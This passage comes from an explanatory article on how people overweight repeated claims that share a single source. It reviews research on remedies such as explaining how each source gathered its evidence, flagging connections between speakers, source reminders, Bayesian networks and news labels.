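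Neither defence gives much support to a rumour like the driver's guess, because the people repeating it are not vouching for him and usually have no opinion about the closure apart from what they have heard. They are more like the journalists who all quoted the one student who saw the bear.

### Which remedies work

Explaining how the sources got their evidence is the best-supported remedy researchers have tried. In the polling study, once people understood that each pollster had collected its own data, they gave more weight to several pollsters than to one. In the experiments about Japan's economy, naming four different sources was not enough, perhaps because readers can't tell from a name whether a source did any separate work.

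Telling people outright that the speakers are connected also seems to help. Madsen and colleagues did this with the shared school. Alister and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which people who knew that several speakers had sat on the same committee gave them no more weight than a single speaker. Enke and Zimmermann found a large improvement when they drew participants' attention to the correlation and to the separate estimates behind the reports.

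Reminders about sources helped much less. Yousif and colleagues told one group in bold type to pay attention to the sources, and asked them to identify the sources before giving a rating. Four articles citing one expert still raised confidence almost as much as four articles citing different experts. When the researchers dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, the shared source was less convincing, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result. The reminder may therefore have led people to discount the shared source slightly. Asking people beforehand whether a shared source is worth less did not reliably help either, even though many answered correctly.

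These aids work better for some people than for others. Connor Desai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Alister and others in which people were slightly more convinced by different experts than by one expert cited repeatedly. Only 23% of participants consistently showed this preference, and they accounted for the average effect.

Breaking the judgement into smaller steps has had mixed results. Strittmatter and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which people double-counted redundant evidence when they gave one overall estimate, but were more sensitive to the redundancy when they judged the parts separately. In their own experiment, they asked participants how likely the second investigator would be to report a tumour if the first had been right, and if the first had been wrong. People answered as though the first report influenced the second, even when the second investigator had never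 seen it. The questions themselves may have suggested a connection.

Strittmatter and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks as an aid for doctors and courts, because software can do the calculation once someone has supplied the probabilities. They did not test whether using one improves people's judgement. When they built a network from each participant's own answers, it did not significantly discount dependent sources, because the answers had not distinguished properly between dependent and independent ones. They also recommend teaching people about dependence. Instruction can improve other kinds of reasoning, but their experiment did not include any.

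Yousif and colleagues ask whether news organisations should label claims as repeated or verified, and whether doing so would make any difference. Their results suggest that a label naming only the original source would do little. The polling study suggests that a label would be more useful if it also showed whether the outlet had gathered its own evidence. Even the information on a good label could be distorted in retelling, because people who pass on a rumour often misstate where it came from.
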